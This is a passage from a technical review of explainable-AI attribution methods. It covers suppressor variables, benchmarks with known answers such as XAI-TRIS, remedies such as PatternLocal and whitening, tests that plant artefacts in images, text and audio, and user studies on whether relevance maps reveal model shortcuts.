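3. With uncorrelated noise, each weight is proportional to the feature's class signal divided by its noise variance. That gives 1/0.8 = 1.25 and −0.632/0.5 = −1.26, which after rescaling are again 0.70 and −0.71. The two classifiers are identical.
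4. In the second dataset, X₂ alone predicts the class with 81% accuracy. It is a spurious feature and the model relies on it, so detection requires a mark.
5. In the first dataset, informativeness forbids a mark on X₂. But the model is the same, and any given input can occur in both datasets, so the method must give X₂ the same score in both cases. One of the two conditions fails.

A better backward rule cannot solve this, because the two situations differ only in the data, not in the network. The covariance of X₂ with the output is 0 in the first dataset and about −1.1 in the second, so Pattern, which uses this covariance, marks X₂ only where it is informative.

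However, Pattern can mark a spurious feature that the model ignores. Suppose the data of Example A also contain a watermark, X₃ = Y + independent noise, and the model gives it a weight of zero. Pattern still marks the watermark, because its covariance with the output is 0.70. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) suggests marking only the features that are associated with the target and that a conventional method also marks. This gives the right answer in all the linear examples. It excludes the suppressor, which has no association with the class, and the watermark, which has no weight, but it keeps the exposure.

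### Is a mark on a suppressor a mistake?

In these examples, the model's score changes when X₂ changes, although X₂ has no association with the class. Both facts are undisputed, but researchers disagree about what it should mean when an explanation method marks a feature as relevant.

In the view that Chen and colleagues call being true to the model, an attribution describes the model, so it should include everything the output depends on. This matters in practice if, for example, the instrument that measures X₂ breaks and returns random values with the same spread as before. The classifier's accuracy then falls from 97% to 81%, below the 87% it could reach without X₂. A user whose map left X₂ unmarked would have had no warning that the model depended on that instrument.

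The opposing argument is that marking such features can mislead readers. Wilming and colleagues describe a disease marker whose normal level differs between men and women, although the disease is equally common in both. A good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex, so the map marks sex. A clinician may then conclude that sex is related to the disease, or even causes it. One who knows that sex is unrelated may instead wrongly decide that the model is untrustworthy.

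This argument depends on people reading a mark as a sign of association with the target. Wilming and colleagues believe that people typically make this assumption, and they point to how researchers discuss brain regions that an explanation has highlighted. The premise is plausible, but neither their belief nor this example comes from a test with readers. If the premise is right, better labelling of the map might also help, since the mistake is in the doctor's inference, not in the score.

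Wilming and colleagues' second argument does not depend on readers. Because the features are correlated, they cannot vary separately in ordinary data, so changing one alone shows little about how a model normally behaves. A real 30-year-old cannot become 70 while keeping a 30-year-old's normal blood pressure. This is a good objection to treating the weight of −0.71 as the effect of X₂ in practice. It is a weaker objection to marking X₂ at all, because faulty instruments, typing errors and a move to a new hospital can all break the usual correlation. Wilming and colleagues accept that knowing a feature's influence on the output can be useful for purposes such as debugging, but they argue that nobody should analyse a model without considering its training data.

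Haufe and colleagues raise the case of a hiring model that uses a protected attribute such as sex only to cancel an irrelevant difference in another feature. Suppose a test underrates women by 5 points, so that a man and a woman of equal ability score 70 and 65. A model that adds 5 points for women rates both at 70, and if ability is independent of sex, so is the model's output. An attribution method that compares each applicant with a man gives sex a relevance of +5 for the woman, which looks like favouritism. If a regulator then orders the company to delete the attribute to prevent discrimination, the ratings return to 70 and 65, and the model discriminates against women.

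The same +5 could appear in a model that gives women an unjustified advantage on a fair test. To tell the two cases apart, the regulator would need data on how the test scores relate to ability for each sex. A rule against any use of the attribute would be easier to enforce with a map, but it would ban both models.

A user searching for shortcuts has to check in the data whether a feature marked as relevant predicts the label. This is simple for a column in a table, such as age or sex, but harder for an image, where someone first has to turn the highlighted patch into a feature they can measure in every picture.

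### The call for formal definitions

Haufe and colleagues conclude that the field needs formal definitions of a correct explanation. They criticise LIME, for example, because its developers did not define which features it should highlight. Without that definition, the algorithm itself defines importance, so it cannot be wrong. They also consider the usual axioms too weak. One axiom requires a score of zero for any feature that the model's function ignores, which is a sensible check but does not show that the other scores are useful for anything.

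One proposed process for developing explanation methods has six steps. Researchers would first find out what information users need and then turn each need into a formal problem. Next they would design a method for that problem, analyse it mathematically and test it on data where the right answer is known. Only then would they improve secondary qualities such as robustness. Because users' needs differ, this process would produce several definitions of correctness.

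Defining a problem formally can reveal that no method could solve it with the information available. An existing example is algorithmic recourse, the search for the smallest real-world change that would alter a model's decision. Once researchers had stated this problem formally, they could show that solving it in general requires complete knowledge of the causal process behind the data, which is rarely available. However, a formal definition cannot guarantee that researchers have formalised the right question, and Haufe and colleagues recommend that teams from several disciplines and professions work together on formalising it.

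### Tests with known answers

Two benchmarks carry out the fifth step, defining correctness by the SAP or something close to it. In the first, which is linear, Wilming and colleagues generated images of 8 × 8 pixels. A class-dependent signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and a distractor unrelated to the class appeared in the upper left and upper right corners. The upper right corner therefore contained no information about the class, but a model could use it to remove the distractor from the upper left. For each of five signal strengths, they made 100 datasets of 1,000 images and trained linear classifiers on them.

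The researchers scored each method by the probability that it ranks an informative pixel above an uninformative one. Guessing would score 0.5. LIME and two methods based on shuffling levelled off at about 0.6, even when the classifiers were almost perfect. LRP and SHAP did moderately well, while Pattern and FIRM approached a perfect score. On one dataset they examined closely, LRP gave the upper right corner much more relevance than the lower left, where the signal was undisturbed.

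Real networks are not linear, so Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, built a harder benchmark. Each image has 64 × 64 pixels and contains one or both of two shapes made of four blocks, a T and an L, on a noisy background. There are four problems:

- Linear: a T in one fixed place or an L in another, added to the background.
- Multiplicative: the same shapes in the same places, multiplied with the background.
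- Rigid: a T or an L in a random position and orientation.
- XOR: both shapes in every image, each either brighter or darker than the background. The class depends on whether the two match.

The background is white noise, in which every pixel is independent, correlated noise, made by smoothing white noise, or a photograph. Smoothing creates suppressors because it makes the pixels beside a shape resemble the background underneath it. A model can subtract these neighboring pixels to make the shape clearer, although they contain no part of the shape.

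For each combination of problem and background, Clark and colleagues generated 40,000 images and adjusted the strength of the shapes until the models reached about 80% accuracy or more. They used a linear model (for the linear problem only), a fully connected network and a convolutional network, and tested 16 attribution methods. The figures for the fully connected network suggest that it did exploit the suppressors:

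| Problem | Weight of shape, white noise | Accuracy | Weight of shape, correlated noise | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.03 | 87.9% | 0.02 | 100.0% |
| Multiplicative | 0.64 | 85.8% | 0.04 | 89.2% |
| Rigid | 0.575 | 88.9% | 0.375 | 99.5% |
| XOR | 0.1 | 99.9% | 0.1 | 100.0% |

In the first three problems, the network was more accurate with correlated noise even though the shapes had less weight in the mixture.

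Clark and colleagues judged the quality of a map mainly by the share of all importance that fell on the shapes, and by how much importance would have to be moved, and how far, to match them. In most cases the maps were worse with correlated noise. The drop in the first measure was largest in the rigid problem. No attribution method was best throughout, and networks with similar accuracy could produce very different maps. With correlated backgrounds, a simple edge detector that had no access to the model beat nearly all the methods in the rigid and XOR problems.

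These results support the suppressor explanation but do not rule out other causes. The shapes had less weight in most of the correlated images, so their faintness may account for part of the drop. Only the XOR problem used the same weight for both kinds of noise. The edge detector also succeeded partly because the shapes stood out clearly, as they had to for the rigid problem to be solved. Clark and colleagues warn that real objects are usually less conspicuous.

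The XOR problem also exposes a gap in the SAP. Each shape is bright in half the images of each class and dark in the other half, so no single pixel is associated with the class, which depends only on the combination of the two shapes' brightness. Under a strict reading of the SAP, a correct map would be blank, but Clark and colleagues count the pixels of both shapes as important because they are associated with the class by construction. That is surely more useful, but it means the benchmark uses a broader definition than the SAP. Wilming and colleagues had already acknowledged in their linear study that the SAP may fail when the information lies in dependencies between features.

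### Remedies and their limits

Pattern works only for linear models. PatternNet and PatternAttribution extend the idea to neural networks by estimating a pattern for each neuron from the data. PatternAttribution can be seen as LRP with a special root point, the estimated noise in the input. In Example A, it gives the informative feature a score of 0.70 and the suppressor a score of zero, so LRP's weakness here is not inherent to the backward pass.

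Both methods did very well on the linear benchmark, but their maps barely resembled the individual images and closely matched the average map. On the XAI-TRIS images, they still did well when the shapes had fixed positions but did worse when the shapes moved. Clark and colleagues observe that both methods seem to learn the complete signal for both classes. This suits the XOR problem, where both shapes are always present in the same places, but not a photograph in which the object could be anywhere.

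PatternLocal, which Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, introduced, recalculates the pattern for each input. It first fits a linear model to the network's behaviour around that input, as LIME does. It then takes real examples from the training data, gives more weight to those near the input, and scores each feature by its covariance with the linear model's output ỹ:

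aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, ỹ) / (Var(ỹ) + λ)

The constant λ keeps the estimate stable when few examples are nearby. Using ỹ instead of the true label ties the explanation to the model.

Gjølbye and colleagues illustrate this with two signals, s₁ and s₂, and a disturbance d. The features are x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, and the class is the sign of s₁ · s₂. The best classifier uses x₃ to remove the disturbance from x₁ and x₂. At a point where s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 1, its local weights are proportional to 1, 2 and 1, so LIME or a gradient would rate the suppressor x₃ as highly as x₁. The covariance of x₃ with ỹ is proportional to 1 − 2 + 1 = 0, and the PatternLocal scores are proportional to 1, 2 and 0.

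The proof uses the covariances of the whole dataset, which is reasonable only if the neighbourhood is wide. In a very small, round neighbourhood, all features vary by about the same amount and almost independently. Their covariances with ỹ are then proportional to the local weights, and the suppressor's score returns to its earlier value. Users therefore have to choose a neighbourhood wide enough to show how the features are correlated but narrow enough to reflect the model's behaviour near the input.

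In tests on XAI-TRIS images, PatternLocal clearly beat the other attribution methods on the XOR and rigid problems, but on rigid shapes with correlated noise it was no better than the edge detectors and sometimes worse. Gjølbye and colleagues also used 7,500 brain scans with artificial lesions. In the examples they show, PatternLocal's maps match the lesions better than LIME's do, and the edge detectors fail because the lesions have no sharp outline.

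Gjølbye and colleagues tuned every method's settings by comparing its maps with the known answers on a separate set of images. This makes the comparison fair, but a hospital that does not know which pixels matter could not tune PatternLocal this way. The method also needs representative training data near each input, and it assumes that the same position means roughly the same thing in every image, which is more realistic for standardised medical scans than for ordinary photographs. The researchers caution that PatternLocal can still mark the wrong features and that its maps are suggestive rather than definitive.

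Another approach is to remove the correlations before training. Whitening transforms the features so that they are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. In *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) applied five whitening and related techniques to the 8 × 8 XAI-TRIS images with correlated noise. They then trained new models on the transformed images and tested 16 attribution methods. The three best techniques all rescale the data along its main directions of variation and then rotate it back, so that each new feature still corresponds to a pixel. Averaged over all methods and problems, these three made the attribution maps almost as good as those for images with white noise. The other two techniques helped less, and the gains varied considerably between attribution methods and between networks.

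Example A shows why whitening may reduce the problem without removing it. Sphering, one of the three successful techniques, replaces X₂ with the mixture −0.32 · X₁ + 1.64 · X₂. The best weights for the new features are in the ratio 0.82 to −0.32, so the second weight is now 39% of the size of the first, whereas before it was slightly larger than the first. The new second feature contains a little of X₁, so it is associated with the class and no longer violates the SAP. But a heatmap would draw its score at the position of the old X₂, which is still uninformative.

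Cholesky whitening, one of the two weaker techniques, only rescales the first feature and removes from each later feature whatever it shares with the earlier ones. If X₂ comes first in Example A, the other feature becomes proportional to X₁ − 1.012 · X₂, which is the combination the best classifier uses, and X₂ gets a weight of zero. If X₁ comes first, the second feature becomes a mixture again. The technique would therefore work perfectly if the suppressor were already known and could be put first. Clark and colleagues processed the pixels row by row from the top left, an order unrelated to the pixels' roles.

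Whitening also requires a new model, so it cannot help explain one already in use. Even for the new model, the improvement depends on where the backward pass stops. If it continues through the whitening step to the original pixels, the gradient in Example A is again proportional to 0.70 and −0.71, because the best classifier is still the same function of those pixels.

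## Tests with planted artefacts, on the maps and on their readers

Nobody knows how many shortcuts the relevance maps missed in the models that recognised horses and aeroplanes, because nobody has a complete list of those models' shortcuts. Researchers can get around this by planting a shortcut themselves. The usual design has four steps:

1. Add an artefact, such as a hospital tag, to the training pictures of one class.
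2. Train one model on the altered pictures and another on the originals.
3. Check by intervention that the first model relies on the artefact and the second does not.
4. Make relevance maps of both models and compare them with the known answer.

The XAI-TRIS images also come with known answers, but those depend on which pixels contain information about the class, whereas the answers in planted-artefact tests depend on what the model uses. The Focus score, the mosaic test from 2021, needs no artefact or new model, but it does not test which cue the model uses.

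For the third step, Adebayo and colleagues introduced the spurious score in 2022. They take pictures that lack the artefact and that the model assigns to other classes, add the artefact, and count how many the model now assigns to the artefact's class j:

spurious score = P(model predicts j with the artefact, given that it did not predict j without it)

If a tag changes a model's answer to "pre-puberty" on 180 of 200 hand X-rays, the score is 0.9. A model counts as spurious if it scores above 0.85 for one of the planted artefacts, and as normal if it scores below 0.1 for every artefact and every class.

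The score counts only changed labels, so a normal model may still respond to the artefact. Suppose the tag adds 2 to the "pre-puberty" score of every X-ray, but another class always leads by 3 or more. The spurious score is then 0, although the output depends on the tag. A map that marks the tag would be correct, but the test would count it as a false alarm.

### Birds on sky and dogs on bamboo

The earlier *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) used whole backgrounds as the artefact. The researchers cut birds and dogs out of photographs, placed all the birds on pictures of sky and all the dogs on pictures of a bamboo forest, and trained a small convolutional network to tell the two classes apart. The network was then 97% accurate on backgrounds that contained no animal, so it had clearly learned to use the backgrounds.

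The researchers compared the maps of 15 attribution methods with two reference maps, using structural similarity (SSIM). The first reference puts all relevance on the background and none on the animal. The second multiplies the first by the method's own map of the empty background. These are some of the averages over 190 pictures:

| Method | Similarity to first reference | Similarity to second reference |
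|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| SHAP | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| LRP-ε | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| LRP-SPAF (a preset sequence of LRP rules) | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| PatternAttribution | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| VarGrad | 0.075 | 0.98 |

A map of random numbers scored about 0.000003, and the researchers concluded that the methods can reveal a spurious background.

The second reference is too lenient to support much of that conclusion. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies when noise is added to the picture, has almost the lowest score in the first column and the highest in the second. An edge detector with no access to the network might also do well in the second column, because its maps of the bamboo with and without a dog in front would differ only where the dog is.

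The first reference avoids this problem, but the study does not report how the maps of a normal network scored on the same pictures. That comparison is needed because a method can pass the background test even if its maps depend little on the layers that make the decision. In another experiment in the study, the LRP-SPAF maps hardly changed when the researchers randomised the weights in the upper layers of VGG-16, consistent with the convergence that Sixt and colleagues had proved. Yet LRP-SPAF has one of the best scores for finding the background.

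The study also tested whether the maps could reveal wrong labels. The researchers flipped 10% of the training labels and compared each mislabelled picture's map with the map from a network that had learned the correct label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for all methods, so a developer would be unlikely to find labelling errors this way.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, dispute the known answer. They trained a model on the same data, and it was highly accurate on the backgrounds alone, on the animals alone, and on both together. Accuracy on empty backgrounds shows that a network can use the background, but the network may also use the animal. A map that marks the dog may therefore be right, even though it would lose points against either reference map.

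### Making the artefact the only clue

Zhou and colleagues solve this problem by making every other feature useless. For a pair of similar bird species, they keep each picture's label with probability r and flip it otherwise. A model that ignores the artefact then has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r). With r = 0.5, the labels are random, so the species doesn't help predict them. They then add the artefact to every picture whose new label is positive.

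A model that does much better than the limit must be using the artefact. Each pair of species had 200 test pictures, and the probability of guessing at least 190 of them correctly is less than 1 in 10⁴³.

The correct map is now known, except that a model may also use the artefact's absence. If positive pictures have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom, the model can answer "negative" because the top is empty. Zhou and colleagues therefore count relevance anywhere that any version of the artefact could appear, and measure its share of the total:

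share = Σ |sᵢ| over the artefact's region / Σ |sᵢ| over the whole picture

They trained 100 networks, each with a random pair of species and one of five artefacts: a watermark, blur, a brightness change, a shift in hue or pixel noise. About 70% of the networks were more than 95% accurate. The researchers examined these with the gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of a picture), Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. No method consistently put nearly all its relevance in the right region. SHAP did best, putting an average of 69% there when the region covered 40% of the picture. Random scores would have put 40% there, so SHAP located the artefact only roughly.

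Some of the relevance outside the region may be legitimate. A network can hardly detect that one part of a photograph is unusually bright without comparing it with the rest, and it may use the rest as a suppressor variable. This explanation is less plausible for a watermark, which the network can detect without using the rest of the image.

The random labels also make the test unlike most real cases. A hospital tag usually appears alongside real signs of disease, so a network can learn both, and the tag may receive only a small part of the relevance. With r = 0.8, 95% accuracy would still prove that the network used the artefact, but it would no longer show how the relevance should be divided.

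### A tag, a stripe and a blur

Adebayo and colleagues (2022) studied whether someone who does not know about a shortcut could find it. Their models sorted X-rays of hands into five stages of bone development, graded X-rays of knees for arthritis, and classified photographs of ten dog breeds. The researchers planted one of three artefacts in a single class: a small tag with the letters of a hospital, a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. They tested the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, but not LRP.

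They used three measures, all based on SSIM:

- Known-signal detection compares the spurious model's map of a picture containing the artefact with a reference map that has all its relevance on the artefact. A high value is good.
- The cause-for-concern measure compares the maps of a spurious and a normal model on pictures without the artefact. A high value is bad, because the user gets no warning.
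- The false-alarm measure compares the two models' maps on pictures with the artefact. A high value is again bad, since the normal model's maps resemble those of a model with a shortcut.

The third measure is ambiguous, because two maps that both miss the tag also resemble each other. A variant avoids this by comparing the normal model's map directly with the reference map. For the tag, that variant and known-signal detection gave the following values:

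| Pictures | Method | Spurious model | Normal model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| | SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| | Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| Knees | Gradient | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| | SmoothGrad | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| | Guided Backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
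| Dogs | Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 | −0.05 |
| | SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.02 |
| | Guided Backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.07 |

Adebayo and colleagues read the spurious model's values on the hand X-rays, 0.65 to 0.81, as successful detection, and the normal model's values, 0.46 to 0.61, as a sign that the methods tend to mark the tag even when the model does not rely on it. Comparing the two models' values makes the methods look worse. On the dog pictures, the maps with the best detection scores barely distinguish the two models, and the normal model's gradient map resembles the reference map more closely than the spurious model's does, so a user who saw the tag highlighted on a dog picture would learn almost nothing about whether the model relied on it.

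Guided Backpropagation has the highest detection score in every group, but it also has the highest score for the normal model. It failed the randomisation tests, so its success in detecting the tag may depend as much on the picture as on the model.

On pictures without the tag, the similarity between the maps of the spurious and normal hand models was 0.35 to 0.39 for three methods and 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation. The researchers conclude that the maps do not reveal an unknown shortcut.

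All the methods did badly on blur. Known-signal detection fell to 0.13–0.21 on the hands, 0.13–0.31 on the knees, and 0.29–0.35 on the dogs. An appendix lists values of 0.49–0.92 for the hand models trained with blur, but the paper does not define the measure, and the values are hard to reconcile with the low scores. The conclusion about blur still agrees with the results of Zhou and colleagues, which Adebayo and colleagues summarise as showing that attribution methods are ineffective for artefacts that are not visible.

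The study tested two other kinds of explanation. TCAV measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept the user defines with example pictures. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied them as concepts, and it raised no false alarms for normal models, but it missed the blur. Influence functions rank the training pictures by their effect on a prediction. They showed the artefact only if the researchers started from a picture that contained it.

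Adebayo and colleagues conclude from these results that, to confirm a suspected visible shortcut, the user should examine relevance maps of pictures that contain the cue, computed for the class that the cue predicts.

### Structural similarity and the missing control

These conclusions depend on SSIM and how its values are interpreted. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and more than 0.75 as high. They justify this scale by measuring the SSIM of unrelated images, which was less than 0.00023 for random noise and less than 0.005 for natural pictures.

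Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, got very different values with artificial maps. They imagined a network that tells hearts from ovals, with a planted stripe as the shortcut, and drew the maps a perfect attribution method would produce, along with maps of pure noise. The noise maps had a similarity of 0.965 to the correct maps. On pictures with the stripe, the perfect maps for a spurious model and a normal model had a similarity of 0.990, even though the first put all relevance on the stripe and the second put it all on the shape.

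The formula for SSIM suggests how noise can score close to 0 in one study and close to 1 in another. For two small patches with the same average brightness, it reduces to

SSIM = (2 · covariance + C) / (variance₁ + variance₂ + C)

where C is a constant that prevents division by zero, usually 0.0009 for pixel values between 0 and 1. Two patches of unrelated noise have a covariance of about 0. If both have a standard deviation of 0.1, SSIM is 0.0009/0.0209, or 0.04. If the standard deviation is 0.01, SSIM is 0.0009/0.0011, or 0.82. The result depends on how strong the noise is, and large areas that are blank in both maps raise the average further.

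The 2020 study also shows that two maps can have a high SSIM even when they rank pixels very differently. Adebayo and colleagues made LRP-ε maps of clothing pictures with two networks, one trained on clothing and one on handwritten digits. The maps had an SSIM of 0.77, which counts as high, but their rank correlation was 0.011, so the order of the pixels by relevance was practically unrelated.

SSIM values are therefore easier to interpret when compared than alone. The table above uses the same measure and reference map for both models, so the differences between the models are more informative than either column alone.

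The cause-for-concern measure has no such comparison. A similarity of 0.37 between a spurious and a normal model is a warning only if two normal models are typically more similar than that. Adebayo and colleagues could have checked this, because they trained five models with different random seeds for each condition, but they don't report it. On their own scale, 0.35 to 0.39 is weak similarity, which would mean that the maps of the spurious and normal models do look different. The measure therefore doesn't establish their conclusion that a user would notice nothing, though the conclusion may still be right, since a user normally has no second model to compare with.

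### A classifier in place of the reader

Cardozo and colleagues replace SSIM with a prediction task. If maps contain information about a shortcut, a classifier should be able to predict from a map whether it came from a spurious or a normal model. The classifier's accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score (EDS), where 0.5 is chance level.

The idea comes from information theory. With equal numbers of maps from the two kinds of model, the lowest possible loss of such a classifier, measured in bits, is

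loss = 1 − D

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of maps. D is 0 if the sets are indistinguishable and 1 if they never overlap. The researchers found that real classifiers rarely got close enough to the lowest possible loss for this to be a useful estimate, so they report accuracy instead.

For each artefact, the researchers trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks. They trained the classifier on the maps of 70 networks of each kind and tested it on the maps of the other 30. Testing on held-out networks provides the control that the earlier measure lacked. Networks trained with different random seeds produce different maps, and a classifier that has only memorised those differences will fail on networks it has never seen.

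On the artificial maps, the score was higher for perfect maps (0.82) than for noise (0.51), as it should be. The perfect maps scored below 1 because a spurious and a normal model should produce the same map when the picture belongs to an unaffected class and contains no artefact.

The researchers then tested Integrated Gradients on simple computer-generated shapes, with a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole picture as the artefact:

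| Artefact | Flat shapes, all pictures | Flat shapes, unaffected classes without the artefact | Solid shapes, all pictures | Solid shapes, unaffected classes without the artefact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The scores for unaffected classes are the most surprising, because these pictures contain no artefact and are unrelated to the class in which the researchers planted it. People saw nothing suspicious in the maps of solid shapes, but the classifier identified the spurious models almost perfectly. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that maps often contain plenty of information about a shortcut in a form that people cannot see.

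This is a good answer to the claim that the maps contain no warning, but it doesn't give users a way to find an unknown shortcut. The classifier had learned from the maps of 140 labelled networks, and the spurious ones all had the same artefact. A hospital with a single suspect model has no such collection. It could train such a collection for a particular tag, but it would already have to know about the tag, and could then test the model much more easily by adding the tag to a few X-rays.

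It is also unclear what the classifier detected. A network that can recognise one class by a stripe may learn less about that class's shape, and its maps may differ overall from those of a normal network. If so, the classifier might be detecting the effects of an easier task, and a different shortcut might have different effects on the maps. Cardozo and colleagues report that the scores did not depend on architecture or training procedure, but the shapes are far simpler than photographs or X-rays.

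### Shortcuts in text

In text, researchers can plant a cue that has no other meaning. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, added invented tokens to film reviews and to Wikipedia comments that people had rated as toxic or harmless. They planted three kinds of shortcut:

- Single token: "#0" marks one class and "#1" the other.
- Token in context: "#0" and "#1" only determine the label if a third special token is also present.
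- Ordered pair: both tokens are present, and the one that comes first determines the label.

The last two resemble shortcuts that models learn without anyone planting them. Bastings and colleagues cite findings that BERT models trained on film reviews largely ignore the rest of a review if it includes a rating such as "3 out of 10". The "3" means nothing by itself, and the same words scattered through the review would not be a rating.

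The altered examples increased each dataset by 20%. For the two shortcuts with several tokens, the researchers also added one of the tokens to some ordinary examples without changing the label, so that this token alone would not reveal the label.

To check whether the models relied on the shortcut, they used a test set in which only the shortcut predicts the label. Models trained on the mixed data reached at least 99.7% accuracy on this set, while models trained on the original data got 50%. On ordinary text, the models trained on the mixed data were on average at most 0.6 points less accurate than those trained on the original data.

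Because the important tokens are known, the researchers could score a map without SSIM. Precision is the share of the k highest-ranked tokens that belong to the shortcut, where k is the number of tokens in the shortcut. Mean rank is how far down the list a reader has to go, on average, to find all the shortcut's tokens. If a review contains an ordered pair and a method ranks the review's tokens "#0", "boring", "plot", "#1", the precision is 1/2 and the rank is 4.

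The comparison covered the gradient, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and LIME, each in several versions. Each number in a token's embedding has its own gradient, so the user has to combine them into one score per token, for example by summing their absolute values or averaging them. The user also has to choose whether to explain the raw score or the probability and, for Integrated Gradients, which reference value to use. These choices gave six versions of the gradient and eight of Integrated Gradients.

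Bastings and colleagues found that these details can strongly affect the result. Some of the most popular versions did poorly even on simple shortcuts, while a method that others had dismissed as too simplistic worked very well for BERT. In one film review, one version of the gradient scored the name "eastwood" highest of all tokens, gradient × input and LIME scored it lowest, and Integrated Gradients gave it a middling score. A developer checking whether the model relied on actors' names could have found support for either answer, depending on the method.

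The researchers recommend choosing a method by planting the kind of shortcut one is worried about. This is practical, but it requires guessing what kind of shortcut to plant. They also limited the test to cues made up of particular words, since a reader would struggle to recognise even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlighted tokens.

### Coughs in speech

In a more recent test using sound, Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) added a cough at a random point in every "happy" recording in a collection of emotional speech (*Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*). The area under the curve (AUC) for recognising happy speech rose from 0.761 to 0.943, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. The increase comes from comparing two networks, so it is indirect evidence that the second relied on the coughs, but it is hard to explain otherwise.

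To explain a prediction, the researchers divided the recording into pieces of a tenth of a second and made about 3,000 copies, each with a random group of pieces silenced. They ran the network on each copy and trained a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) to predict the network's output from which pieces were silenced. The pieces that mattered most to the forest's prediction formed the relevance map. These maps located the coughs with an average AUC of 0.92, meaning that a piece with a cough ranked above a piece without one about 92% of the time.

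Bolaños and colleagues also show the map of a network trained on the original recordings. It mainly highlights the word "great" and, more weakly, phrases such as "fully approve", but it also gives the cough some importance. The researchers think the cough did affect this network slightly, because its training data probably contained few coughs. If they are right, the map is correct, but it would be a mistake to read it as evidence of a learned shortcut. The published figure of 0.92 measures only detection, and there is no matching figure for how often maps of the original network highlight coughs.

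To check deletion tests, the researchers also trained a network to count the kicks in drum recordings where they knew the position of each kick. SHAP scored best on a deletion test but was the worst method at locating the kicks. Masking pieces with noise worked better for drums, while silence worked better for the speech, music and dogs in another collection. Users who audit a single model with one default setting may therefore get a poor map for reasons unrelated to the shortcut.

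### What people do with the maps

An accurate map is useful only if its reader draws the right conclusion from it. In the 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people, most with some experience of machine learning, to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw pictures of dogs with the model's predictions and relevance maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. One model was trained on ordinary pictures of ten breeds. Another was trained on pictures in which each breed had its own background, such as a canyon for beagles and snow for Great Pyrenees, and participants saw it tested on pictures of the same kind.

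| Map | Normal model, median | Normal model, mean | Spurious model, median | Spurious model, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 3.88 | 2 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3.77 | 2 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 2.81 | 3 | 3.05 |

The researchers describe participants as uncertain about the spurious model, because some still recommended it. But participants' ratings depended heavily on which map they saw. With the gradient and SmoothGrad, they rated the spurious model more than 1.5 points lower on average than the normal model, and most said the map did not highlight the part of the picture they expected. With Integrated Gradients, they rated the spurious model slightly higher than the normal one.

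The maps may not fully explain the lower ratings. No group saw the predictions without a map, and participants may have become suspicious because every beagle was standing in a canyon. Participants firmly rejected models with other faults, such as random labels in training, but mostly because the predictions were visibly wrong. A shortcut is harder to notice because the predictions are right as long as the cue is present.

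The 2022 study added the missing control group and varied what people knew. Adebayo and colleagues recruited 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, and told only some of them that the model might rely on a spurious signal. The median ratings were as follows:

| Explanation | Normal model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Spurious model, not warned | Spurious model, warned |
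|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only TCAV led participants to reject the spurious model, and only when they had been given a warning. The researchers conclude that relevance maps are ineffective when people use them. This seems right for deciding whether to deploy a model, since a median of 3 is the middle of the scale.

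The maps still had some use. Participants who saw only the predictions gave the spurious model a 4, and those who saw SmoothGrad maps gave it a 3, whether or not they had a warning. The difference was statistically significant among those without a warning. A reader with doubts might test the model further, but the study asked participants only for a judgement and gave them no way to run tests.

Surprisingly, the warning did not make SmoothGrad more effective, possibly because a general warning does not tell readers which highlighted area to distrust. TCAV has an advantage here because readers do not have to recognise the cue in a pattern of coloured pixels. It gives a score for a named concept, such as the hospital tag, though someone must first think to test for that concept.

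Neither study showed LRP maps to its participants. Adebayo and colleagues cite a 2020 user study by Alqaraawi and colleagues, in which LRP maps improved people's understanding of an image classifier but gave them limited help in predicting its output on new pictures. An auditor needs something close to that predictive ability, since someone who understands a shortcut should be able to predict which pictures will fool the model.

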